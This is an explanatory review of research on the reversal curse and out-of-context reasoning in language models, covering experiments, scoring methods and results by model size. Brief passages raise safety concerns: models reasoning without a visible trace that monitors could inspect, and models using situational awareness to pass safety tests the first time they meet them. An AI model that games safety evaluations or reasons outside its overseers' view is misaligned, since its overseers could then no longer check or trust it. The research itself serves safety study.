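# The Reversal Curse and Out-of-Context Reasoning: How the Results Held Up in Larger and Later Language Models

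## Background: what a model can do with facts it was trained on

The reversal curse is a failure of large language models that researchers described in September 2023. A model trained on a fact in one order ("A is B") cannot retrieve it when a question gives B and asks for A. Such a retrieval would draw on a broader ability called out-of-context reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion from training material when neither the material nor the steps to the conclusion appear in the question. In 2024, another team under the same project lead reported striking successes of that broader ability. In these early results, models failed at an inference that looks trivial to a person but succeeded at some that look much harder.

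### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

The models at issue are autoregressive, which means that they predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a loss. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

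Every term in the loss conditions only on earlier tokens. If a document reads "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", the loss falls when the model gives more probability to the description after the name, but no term measures the probability of the name after the description. The loss also doesn't depend on whether the document is true. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taken out of context* that the objective in pretraining, the long first stage of training, is to predict the next word of human documents.

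Finetuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller dataset that the experimenter chooses. It changes the model's weights, so the model retains what it learns whatever the next prompt contains. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the information in it is available only while it is in the context window, which is the text the model processes at one time. Using information from the context window is called in-context learning.

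The same model can behave quite differently depending on whether a fact is in its prompt or only in its weights. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model family from 2020, a prompt containing a statement and three worked examples, and had it reverse the statement. All four model sizes scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one. The models could therefore make the inference when the fact was in the prompt, but it remains to be seen what they do when the fact is only in the weights.

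Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, built a whole study on this contrast. They took a set of documents and either finetuned a model on it or pasted it into the prompt, then asked the same test questions both ways. (For the largest sets they pasted in only an eighth of the documents, since the models coped less well as the prompt grew.)

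### Out-of-context reasoning, and three cases of it

This report uses the definition of out-of-context reasoning from Owain Evans of the research organisation Truthful AI, who managed the projects behind both the reversal result and the 2024 successes. His March 2026 primer, *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), applies the term when a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning but "the reasoning is not present in the context window". The reasoning might happen in the forward pass, the single run of computation that turns the input into a prediction of the next token, or some of it might happen earlier, during training. Both logical inference and inference from statistical evidence count. Chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before the answer, does not count because those steps are then in the context window.

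Three cases fall under this definition, and it helps to keep them apart, since the evidence on each has gone its own way.

**Reversing a fact.** A model is trained on text containing "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and is then asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Answering takes one very short step from one premise. This is a reverse query, because it starts from the name that comes second in the training text. A forward query, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", keeps the original order.

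In latent two-hop reasoning, a model combines two facts without writing out the intermediate step. Evans's example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" without first writing "1989" has presumably combined two separate facts internally. In a December 2023 talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2023) sketched two ways this could work. The model could fetch the facts one after another while it computes the answer, or training could already have merged them into a single fact for the model to fetch. He thought fetching alone was unlikely to work for a long chain of, say, a hundred premises.

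**Inferring a hidden rule or fact from many examples.** In this kind of test, no training document states the rule or fact. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, finetuned a model on distances between known cities and a place labelled "City 50337", for instance that it lies 16,900 km from Sydney, and then asked what City 50337 was. The answer was Paris. Formally, a process $\varphi_T$ produces training documents from a hidden value $z$ (the identity of the city), and another process $\varphi_E$ produces test questions. The questions differ in form from the documents, and the model can answer them well only if it has learned $z$. None of the training documents appears in the prompt at test time. *Connecting the Dots* calls success on such a test inductive out-of-context reasoning.

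The definition of out-of-context reasoning is not very sharp, as researchers have mostly said themselves. *Taken out of context* gave an early version, which required that the prompt and the relevant training document be related in a way that takes a "sophisticated semantic understanding" to see. The paper acknowledges that it does not define that phrase rigorously, and that nearly everything a language model does relies to some degree on information outside the prompt. A commenter on the forum post announcing *Connecting the Dots* found the word "reasoning" dubious unless a model is said to reason every time it produces a token. Reasoning is also hard to tell from memory, since a model may answer a two-fact question correctly because some document stated the answer outright. Evans's primer says that "often we do not know for sure" which of the two happened.

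Other papers define out-of-context reasoning differently. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, covers only simple relations such as equality and "less than", with axioms that the model sees just in training. *Generalization or Hallucination* uses the term for deducing implications by associating concepts, even when they have no causal link, so false conclusions can count as well as true ones. A result about "out-of-context reasoning" in one paper may therefore not apply to another paper's use of the term, and it is safer to check which of the three cases an experiment tested.

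### Scoring an answer

Most of the experiments use one of three measures, and they can give very different pictures of the same model.

Exact-match accuracy is the simplest measure. The experimenter has the model write an answer at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token, and counts the answer as right if it matches the expected string. This is strict, especially for long descriptions, which a model can paraphrase correctly and still be marked wrong, whereas a two-word name leaves little room for paraphrase. Exact match also misses partial learning. If finetuning made the correct name seven times more probable, but another name was still the most probable, accuracy would stay at zero.

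To catch that, Berglund and colleagues prompted the model with a description $d$ and compared the log-probability of the correct name, $\log P(n \mid d)$, with that of a random name from the same dataset, $\log P(n_r \mid d)$. A natural log-probability of −10 is a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the comparison can detect differences among answers that the model would almost never write. They averaged over ten differently worded prompts per fact, then ran one statistical test for a difference in means and another for any difference between the two distributions.

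Berglund and colleagues argue that training on "A is B" should make a model more likely to produce "B is A" because people vary the order in which they state things. A corpus that contains "A is B" is therefore more likely to contain "B is A" than to contain a reversed statement about a random pair. A good predictor would learn this pattern and raise the probability of the reversed sentence at least a little. The fact that "B is A" follows logically from "A is B" is not quite enough to justify this expectation, since models learn to predict what people would write, and a model might in some sense have made the deduction and still not produce it. If the correct name does no better than a random one, the training has had no detectable effect in the reverse direction, which is a far stronger finding than a wrong answer.

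In a forced choice, the experimenter fixes the candidates. Lampinen and colleagues compared the likelihoods the model gave to the correct name and three wrong ones, without showing it the list. Guessing would score 25%. Treutlein and colleagues printed five lettered options in many of their prompts, which puts chance at 20%, and ran each question through all 120 orderings of the options. Forced choice is a lenient test because even a faint preference for the right candidate counts as a correct answer. The difficulty also depends heavily on the wrong candidates. Picking France from a list of France, Brazil and Japan is easier than picking it from a list of France and its neighbours. Scores can also fall well below chance. After finetuning in one order, Lampinen and colleagues' model scored near zero on reversals because it always gave higher likelihood to names that had appeared at the end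 of training sentences, regardless of the question.

Chance is also not always the right baseline. A model that has learned nothing about City 50337 might still say "Paris", because Paris is famous. For free-form answers, Treutlein and colleagues therefore measured how often the model gave the target answer when the prompt asked about a *different* unknown item, and counted only the excess over that rate as success. With 19 hidden functions and a model that always names one of them, this baseline is 1 in 19, or about 5%.

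### Invented facts, and what a change of model tests

To test for reversal, researchers need to know the order in which the model saw the two parts of a fact. Nobody outside the developer knows this for facts about real people. A model that correctly names Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may have been trained on a sentence that begins with her name. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from real celebrities tentative for this reason. Their main experiments use facts they had GPT-4 make up, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a body of real-world knowledge with short nonsense words, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes" while the relations between them stayed the same. They then checked that the model scored near chance before finetuning, as it should if the facts are new to it.

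Synthetic datasets make these experiments less realistic. The datasets are small and uniform, and experimenters usually train models on them by finetuning, because pretraining a large model for one experiment costs too much. *Taken out of context* notes that pretraining could make a fact either harder or easier for a model to use. The fact is harder to find in a vast and varied corpus, but that variety might also give the model more related knowledge to connect it to.

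Claims that a finding "held up" in other models need some care because they can mix changes in size with other changes. Strictly, a *larger* model is one from the same family with more parameters, as when Berglund and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-3 at 350 million and 175 billion parameters. This comparison comes closest to isolating size. Even then, the bigger model may do better out of context only because it is better at the underlying task, in which case it would improve just as much with the facts in the prompt.

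A *later* model differs from an earlier one in more than size. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four inductive tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, but OpenAI had not disclosed whether the two shared an architecture or a finetuning method, and Treutlein and colleagues called for more careful experiments before anyone drew confident conclusions about scale. Researchers can use a model from *another family*, such as Meta's Llama instead of OpenAI's GPT, to test whether a result depends on one developer's data and training recipe. If the model's weights are open, they can also control the finetuning themselves, whereas a commercial interface hides the finetuning algorithm.

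### Where the results came from

In the summer of 2023, the group discovered the reversal failure while working on *Taken out of context*, a study of whether a model could act on descriptions it had read only in training. In its discussion of limitations, the paper reports that a model finetuned on a sentence about "Johann Xavier Smith", the mayor of the invented town of Icardsville, did not predict his name after a mention of the office. It calls this effect the "Curse of Reversal". The later paper's contributions statement credits the discovery to Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland.

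Both papers acknowledge "extensive support" from SERI MATS, a fellowship programme that connects new AI alignment researchers with mentors. The programme's page for the reversal paper lists four of its seven authors as fellows: Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong, Max Kaufmann and Stickland. According to the acknowledgements in *Connecting the Dots*, which do not mention MATS, Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and Jan Betley did the work in an Astra Fellowship at Constellation. Evans managed all three projects, which is a reason to give extra weight to later results from people outside his group.

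Evans became interested in the subject because of AI safety, and he explained its importance in the 2023 talk. If out-of-context reasoning is strong and grows with scale, models could piece together facts that their developers had deliberately removed from the training data, or form plans, without leaving a written trace to inspect. If it is weak and stays weak, models have to reach new conclusions in visible text, which people or other models can monitor. In the results of 2023 and 2024, models failed to reverse facts but succeeded at inferring some unstated ones. Those models are now several generations old, which leaves open whether later models still fail to reverse facts and whether the successes at inference replicated.

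## The first out-of-context experiments and the effect of model size in 2023

*Taken out of context*, the study that found the reversal failure, mainly examined whether a model can act on a description of a behaviour without having seen an example of it. Berglund and colleagues were concerned about safety testing because training data includes papers and code that describe safety tests. A model that could act on those descriptions might pass a test the first time it was given, even if the model was unsafe.

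### Seven invented chatbots

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German. Aardvark gives the international calling code of a country, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, Narwhal labels the sentiment of a passage, and Kakapo picks the name out of a text. Albatross answers questions incorrectly, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The finetuning data described these tasks but contained no examples of the chatbots doing them.

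At test time, the prompt contained a chatbot's name and a user's input, such as "What's the weather like?", and the model had to write the reply. No prompt for Pangolin mentioned German, so the model had to retrieve the description from its weights and act on it. Each chatbot got 100 test inputs. Automatic checks, most of them simple, such as a language detector for Pangolin, marked each reply right or wrong. The overall score was the average across the seven chatbots.

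The models were four sizes of GPT-3 and two of LLaMA-1, the first generation of Meta's Llama family. All six were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

The first attempt failed. Berglund and colleagues wrote one sentence for each chatbot, put 300 copies of each sentence in the finetuning set, and trained the largest GPT-3 on it for up to five passes. The model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before finetuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic marking of one task.

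### Why rewording the descriptions mattered

Ordinary training data repeats a fact many times in different words. To imitate this, Berglund and colleagues had ChatGPT write 300 rewordings of each description. One rewording of "The Pangolin AI replies in German" was "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". The largest GPT-3 model scored 17% after training on these rewordings.

They also added three more chatbots to the data, with both descriptions and worked examples of their behaviour, so that the model could learn that a description predicts what a chatbot does. Without rewordings, these examples did not raise accuracy on the seven test chatbots above the untrained baseline. Rewording even a tenth of the documents was enough to raise accuracy above that baseline. In this setup, varied wording was both necessary and sufficient for any success.

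Nobody had tested why rewording helps. One plausible explanation is that a model can lower its loss on 300 identical sentences by memorising a string of words, which is of little use when a prompt starts differently. With 300 different sentences, it may instead learn the content they share. In a LessWrong comment on *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs* (2023), the post that announced the study, a reader asked whether the benefit came from variety itself or from a few especially useful sentences. The study's team replied that a few useful sentences seemed more likely, but this was a guess. Some rewordings also change the original order. For example, "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" puts the language before the name. The experiment therefore can't show what rewording does when the order stays fixed, which matters for the reversal failure.

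The failure with a single wording is a reason to be cautious about negative results in this field, since a model can store a fact and still be unable to use it because of how the training data presented it. Berglund and colleagues found that even their smallest models, given enough reworded data, could recall a chatbot's description when answering questions they hadn't seen. Acting on the description was harder, and small models were relatively worse at it.

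### Accuracy by size

The main comparison of model sizes used both the rewordings and the worked examples for the three extra chatbots. The table gives the mean over all seven tasks and the scores on four of them. The LLaMA-1 mean is a plain average of the seven task scores that Berglund and colleagues report.

| Model | Parameters | Mean | Quokka (fixed phrase) | Raccoon (antonym) | Aardvark (calling code) | Pangolin (German) |
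|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada | 0.4 billion | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 1.3 billion | 14% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3 curie | 6.7 billion | 29% | 90% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 175 billion | 37% | 100% | 70% | 60% | 0% |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 billion | 22% | 76% | 51% | 0% | 9% |
| LLaMA-1 | 13 billion | 23% | 98% | 31% | 0% | 0% |

Berglund and colleagues concluded that accuracy improves with size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA families. The averages do rise, but much of the small models' average comes from one task, Quokka, which requires repeating a phrase that appears word for word in the training data. Without Quokka, davinci averages roughly 25% on the other six tasks and curie about 18%, while ada and babbage both fall to about 2%, the same as davinci without finetuning. The smaller LLaMA model does slightly better on these six tasks than the larger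 one, at about 13% against 11%. Accuracy therefore seems to jump between the two smaller GPT-3 models and the two larger ones rather than rise steadily, and it shows hardly any trend in the LLaMA models.

A commenter on *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs* raised much the same objection, suggesting that the small models had merely associated the word "Quokka" with the phrase. The respondent answered that scaling results usually look smooth only after averaging over many tasks, and cited a second run of the experiment on separate tasks, which didn't include Quokka's. In that run, accuracy again rose with size and babbage beat ada. This is decent evidence that the trend isn't an artefact of one task, though the respondent conceded that hundreds of tasks would have been better than seven.

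Davinci never answered in German with the standard prompt for Pangolin, the study's running example. Its average across tasks varied widely with the prompt's wording, from 42% with a prompt in the same format as the worked examples to 5% with one that imitated Python code and included a worked example. With the two prompts that added a worked example, no GPT-3 model scored above 8%, so the size trend nearly disappeared.

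Larger models may have improved partly because they were better at the tasks themselves, such as recalling Zimbabwe's calling code. To check this, Berglund and colleagues tested the models again with the task description in the prompt. Larger models did better in this condition too. Between the GPT-3 models with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, the in-context score rose more than the out-of-context score, which was already lower.

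### Linking two documents, and a reward for German

In a harder version, the prompt identified the chatbot by its maker instead of by name, for example as "Latent's AI assistant", where Latent is an invented company. Some training documents stated that Latent had released Pangolin and others that Pangolin answers in German, but none stated both. The model had to combine the two facts without writing out the link between them.

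The best score was 9%, from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. Most tasks stayed near zero whatever the prompt, but the German task was an exception. With one of the prompts, GPT-3 models answered in German on most of the test inputs, although they had not done so when the standard prompt named Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues argue that out-of-context reasoning is the only explanation, and it is hard to see why else a model would reply in German to an English question about an unnamed company's assistant. But a single task under a single prompt is weak evidence for a general ability to combine facts, and much stronger evidence on two-hop reasoning came only with later models.

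Even if finetuning on descriptions of a behaviour rarely produces it, the descriptions can still have large effects when further training rewards that behaviour. Berglund and colleagues also finetuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the chatbot descriptions and then trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher score. The prompts, all in English, asked how Pangolin would review a film. A reply earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and a further 10 for being in German. After 500 updates, the model was replying in German 88% of the time and averaging 9.16 points. A control model, trained the same way but without the descriptions of Pangolin, learned to write positive reviews but not to reply in German, and its score levelled off at 0.94. These figures are averages over 50 runs for each model.

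### Telling reliable sources from unreliable ones

The chatbot descriptions were all true within the experiment, but real training data contain many false claims. Berglund and colleagues therefore built a dataset of 60 chatbots, with conflicting claims about each one from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, further documents showed which outlet was right. The largest GPT-3 then had to state the task of each of the remaining 20.

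When TechNews had been right every time, the model gave the TechNews answer for 98% of the new chatbots. It did so for 100% when TechNews was 90% reliable, 92% when it was 75% reliable, and 60% when the two outlets were equally reliable. This test only required the model to recall what an outlet had claimed. When Berglund and colleagues asked it to behave as the reliable outlet described, their early results were inconclusive.

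Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, further examined what such a model has learned. (Berglund and colleagues took the term "out-of-context" from an early version of this work.) Their main model was the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an openly available model family. In questions about 4,000 famous people, they replaced most of the names with random strings, so a question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "queen". Separate documents defined the strings, for instance by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two meaningless six-letter tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other never did.

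The second round of finetuning contained only definitions of new strings, some with each tag, and no questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round rewarded this difference, and the training loss was essentially the same for both tags. Ordinary training in the first round had changed how much the model learned from later documents, depending on their apparent source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, and they describe the effect as small but significant, based on 20 repetitions.

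Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had expected this because a model can't tell a consistent definition from an inconsistent one unless it already knows the relevant facts, for example that Socrates did not live in the UK. They also found the effect in Llama-2 at 7 billion parameters and in the larger GPT-Neo models. Results were mixed for T5, which has a different architecture. In the two-stage test, the effect was clear on questions about people but seemed to be absent on questions about books and films.

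Two results complicate the idea that the model had learned to trust a source. When asked directly which name a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why. The effect also mostly disappeared when the string came after the person's name in a definition, which fits the reversal failure.

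### Descriptions against examples

Neither of these studies gave the model a strong reason to ignore a reliable description. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested descriptions that contradicted a pattern in the training examples. In one task, the examples were short profiles of teachers. About 80% of teachers from European countries were men and about 80% of those from African countries were women, or the other way round. Other documents stated that the pattern was reversed in one country, which was absent from the examples. The task tested whether the model would follow the continent's pattern or the statement about that country.

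It mostly followed the continent, with a slight shift towards the statement. Meinke and Evans measured the shift by comparing a model $M$, trained on examples and descriptions, with a model $D$, trained on the examples alone:

$$\log\frac{p_M(y_{+})}{p_M(y_{-})}-\log\frac{p_D(y_{+})}{p_D(y_{-})}$$

Here $y_{+}$ is the output that the description favours and $y_{-}$ is the alternative. The shift is measured in nats, and a shift of 0.7 nats roughly doubles the odds.

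For GPT-3 the shift was 0.31 nats at 0.4 billion parameters, 0.18 at 1.3 billion, 0.36 at 6.7 billion and 0.52 at 175 billion. The largest model was more than 400 times the size of the smallest, but its shift was less than twice as large. For Llama-2 the shift fell from 1.46 nats at 7 billion parameters to 0.99 at 13 billion. Both Llama-2 models shifted more than the largest GPT-3 did, so model family made more difference than size.

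The shifts shrank but mostly persisted when the prompt named a capital city instead of the country, or when the descriptions avoided the words "male" and "female", so word matching alone doesn't explain them. They were small in practical terms. On a separate task, where a Llama-2 chat model had learned from examples to refuse to give medical advice, descriptions in favour of giving it for certain body parts produced a shift of 0.58 nats. Meinke and Evans compare that to going from a 1% to a 3% chance of giving advice, but by their own formula the chance rises to slightly under 2%.

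### What people expected of larger models

Two of the three studies expected such abilities to increase in future models. Berglund and colleagues proposed using out-of-context reasoning to forecast situational awareness, by which they mean a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. They thought base models of the time had very little of it and future systems would probably have more. But they wrote that even scores close to 100% on their tests would not show that a model had a dangerous form of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected implicit meta-learning to become more prevalent as models and datasets grew.

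Meinke and Evans had the same expectation, citing the chatbot results, but did not find strong evidence for it. Because they found no clear trend, they saw no current cause for concern about this ability, but they wanted researchers to keep monitoring it.

The disagreement may come partly from how learning was measured. The chatbot score, like exact match, misses partial learning, so a larger model that passes the threshold can seem to have gained a new ability. Even the 0.4-billion-parameter model responded to descriptions when measured by log-odds, which does detect partial learning. The tasks also differed, since the chatbot test had no examples that contradicted the descriptions.

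All of this evidence comes from models of 2023 and earlier. Apart from OpenAI's davinci models, none of those tested had more than 13 billion parameters, and nearly all were base models. OpenAI was already planning to withdraw the original GPT-3 models when Meinke and Evans wrote. They ran a few tests on the replacement, davinci-002, and found a similar but somewhat weaker effect. Later researchers have mostly studied different questions as well as different models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), for example, also trains models on descriptions of behaviour, but then tests whether they can infer who produced examples of that behaviour.

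## The original reversal experiments of September 2023

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues ran three experiments. In two, they finetuned models on invented material, so they knew the order of every training sentence. In the other, they asked already trained models about real celebrities such as Tom Cruise. This test was less controlled because the order of the training text is unknown.

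### Invented celebrities

GPT-4 generated the fictitious names and descriptions, with each description meant to fit exactly one person. Berglund and colleagues randomly divided the pairs into three subsets of 30 facts. In one subset the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another, the description always came first. The third subset gave each fact in both orders, but never in the same document. The researchers included this subset so that the model could learn that a fact stated in one order often appears in the other order too, and they did not test the model on it.

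Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the order of the original sentence, since rewording had made such a difference with the invented chatbots. Facts given in both orders had 30 paraphrases in each order, so the dataset had 3,600 documents, each a short sentence about one person.

The training files split each sentence into a prompt and a completion, but Berglund and colleagues computed the loss on both, so the model trained on names and descriptions alike. Some early readers suspected that the format caused the reversal failure, because a model trained only on completions gets no practice at producing what is in the prompt.

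The researchers tested each fact with ten new prompts and scored the answers by exact match. The results for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, are below.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The difference between 50.0% and 96.7% is partly due to exact match, which is stricter on descriptions than on names. For the same reason, the 0.0% is more informative than the 0.1%. The model only had to produce a short name to score above zero, and picking at random among the 30 correct names would have scored 3.3%. Berglund and colleagues compare the result to what a model would score by answering with random names from the description-first subset, names it had learned to put at the end of a sentence. Lampinen and colleagues later found that their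 own finetuned model also answered this way.

The researchers also ran their log-probability comparison on the name-first facts, with four sizes of GPT-3 and three finetuning runs for each size.

| GPT-3 size | Correct name, by run | Random name, by run | p-value, difference in means | p-value, difference in distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −10.69, −10.71, −11.12 | −10.54, −10.28, −10.15 | 0.77, 0.47, 0.15 | 0.96, 0.81, 0.24 |
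| 1.3 billion | −10.31, −9.93, −11.43 | −9.32, −9.65, −10.98 | 0.11, 0.62, 0.43 | 0.39, 0.39, 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | −10.41, −10.56, −10.20 | −9.61, −10.0, −9.26 | 0.24, 0.32, 0.07 | 0.14, 0.59, 0.14 |
| 175 billion | −10.47, −19.49, −10.87 | −10.28, −18.79, −11.15 | 0.81, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.59, 0.81, 0.81 |

None of the twelve runs shows a significant difference on either test, and there is no trend with size. With only 30 facts per run, the tests could miss a small advantage for the correct name, but in eleven of the runs the random name was slightly more probable, by about half a nat on average over all twelve. This doesn't show that training made the correct name less likely. If some of the random names came from the description-first subset, the model would tend to favour them after any description.

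Berglund and colleagues then tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of documents per weight update) on the smallest GPT-3, and 12 on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1. Accuracy on reversals stayed near zero throughout. They also built a larger dataset of 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per subset and 100 paraphrases per fact. After one training run on the smallest GPT-3, reverse accuracy was 0.0% for both subsets. Forward accuracy was 99.9% for description-first facts but only 9.8% for name-first facts, perhaps because the model had seen so many wordings of each description that it rarely reproduced the expected one.

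In a final variation, the researchers used prompt tuning, which trains a short series of input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They trained Llama-1 7B this way on 30 wordings of a single fact. The model's loss on the reversed fact was about the same whether the prompt contained the right description or an unrelated one.

### Reversed instructions

The other finetuning experiment used instructions instead of biographical facts. Berglund and colleagues compiled 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One dataset gave each pair as an instruction with the question first ("Answer [question] with [answer]"), and a second put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]"). For 1,000 of the pairs, each dataset also contained the question followed by its answer, as a worked example. Berglund and colleagues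 tested the model on the other 100 pairs, for which the training data contained only the instruction.

The models were Llama-1 with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, with five runs each. All of them scored above 80% when the instructions had put the question first, and below 7% when the instructions had put the answer first. A score of 7% is higher than a model would get by picking among the trained answers at random, but a model can beat random picking just by choosing an answer that suits the question, because the two are related in meaning. Accuracy also fluctuated between 0% and 7% during training, whereas gradual learning would have produced a steadier rise.

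This is arguably the stronger of the two negative results. In the celebrity dataset, the model had 30 facts from which to learn that order can change. Here it had 1,000 answer-first instructions, each with a matching question-to-answer example, and it still didn't apply the pattern to the remaining 100.

### What "robust" and "data augmentation" covered

In their abstract, Berglund and colleagues call the reversal curse "robust across model sizes and model families" and "not alleviated by data augmentation". Both claims are accurate but narrower than a quick reading suggests.

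The researchers finetuned four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and Llama-1, at 7 billion for the celebrity experiment and at 7, 13 and 30 billion for the instruction experiment. All were base models. The researchers tested the largest models least thoroughly. They chose the training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and reused them for the larger ones, and they ran the 40,000-document dataset only on the smallest. They did not finetune GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

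"Data augmentation" meant adding paraphrases, all in the original order, and the auxiliary facts in both orders. Berglund and colleagues did not use reversal augmentation, which would have added reversed versions of the facts they were testing. A model trained on those versions would no longer need to reverse anything. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that reversed training data fails to help, and later researchers tried training on it.

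The one-sentence documents were also unlike ordinary text, which, as Berglund and colleagues point out, often contains both orders. An article might call Valentina Tereshkova the first woman in space, then begin the next sentence with the description and return to her name. The invented sentences deliberately leave out the second order. This isolates the failure well, but the results provide little evidence of how often it would affect a model trained on normal documents.

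### Real celebrities and their parents

To look for the effect in models already in public use, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of the parent in each pair, and it named the celebrity 33% of the time.

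The two percentages have different denominators. The 79% is a share of all the questions about parents, while the 33% is a share of the 1,573 pairs that came from GPT-4's own answers. GPT-4's forward score on those pairs is therefore 100% by construction, which biases the comparison toward the forward direction. GPT-3.5 and the Llama-1 models give a fairer comparison because their answers were not used to select the pairs, and they too were much better at naming the parent than the child.

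The paper also gives a lower figure for GPT-4, 28%, and the difference seems to come from scoring. The reverse question was "Name a child of [name]", which a model can answer correctly with the celebrity's sibling. To allow for this, the researchers asked each question ten times at temperature 1, a setting at which answers vary between tries. For the 33% figure, a pair counted as a success if GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten tries. The 28% appears in the caption of a chart, where the score for GPT-3.5 is the mean over the ten tries. The caption doesn't give the rule for GPT-4, but it is presumably the same. If so, GPT-4 was right in about 85% of its tries on the pairs it got right at least once, so for most parents it named the celebrity either nearly every time or never.

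OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, in which case it might claim not to know who Mary Lee Pfeiffer is. Berglund and colleagues raised this possibility and tested Llama-1 because of it, since the Llama-1 base models had gone through no instruction tuning or training on human feedback. Llama-1 showed the gap too. Privacy training therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could still account for part of GPT-4's score.

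The score also depends on the prompt, and Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly different wording could raise it. Their prompt told the model to answer "I don't know" when it was unsure, and one of its three worked examples gave that answer, which may have encouraged GPT-4 to do the same for obscure names. The 33% is best taken as a result for one prompt, not as a measure of how much GPT-4 knows.

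Tom Cruise's mother is less famous than he is, and other people may share her name. The question about her son could also be harder for these reasons, which are unrelated to word order in the training data, and changing the prompt would not remove this difficulty. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the parent's name comes first in fewer training sentences, but they had no way to check, which makes the finetuning results more important.

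### Evidence from pretraining

A critic could reasonably say that the failure belongs to finetuning alone. Two other groups reported evidence against this at about the same time.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, worked with pretrained models at Anthropic of up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one more sequence were in its training data. For a training sequence $z_m$ and a quantity of interest $f$, here the log-probability of a particular completion, the influence is

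$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, \mathbf{H}^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the sequence, and $\mathbf{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The value is large when learning $z_m$ would shift the weights in a direction that also makes the completion more likely. Computing $\mathbf{H}^{-1}$ exactly is hopeless for a large model, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation.

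They first noticed the order effect in real training data. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the training sequences that most raised the probability of "George Washington" consistently had a phrase like "first President" before the name. They then wrote test sequences about an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Reworded sequences stayed influential as long as the name came last, but putting the name first reduced their influence considerably.

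Some influence remained even then, so Grosse and colleagues deleted the words about the presidency from the reversed sentence, and the influence did not change. The remaining influence therefore came from the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone, and the model had learned nothing about the relation between the man and the office. This agrees with the finding, reached by a completely different method, that a correct name does no better than a random one.

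The effect also extended to translation. For a prompt that asked for a Mandarin version of an English passage, the most influential sequences mostly had English first and Mandarin second. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the two languages cut the influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, it fell by less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but a sequence with no English scored 0.020, so the swap removed most of the influence added by pairing the languages.

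Model size made no apparent difference to the effect of word order. Grosse and colleagues describe the translation result as consistent across their model sizes, and for the question about the first president the pattern held in the larger models even as the wording of the influential sequences became more varied. Larger models did generalise more abstractly in other ways. In the smallest model, with 810 million parameters, the influential sequences often just shared words with the prompt. In the 52-billion-parameter model they tended to share its theme, and English text had more influence on the same query in Korean or Turkish.

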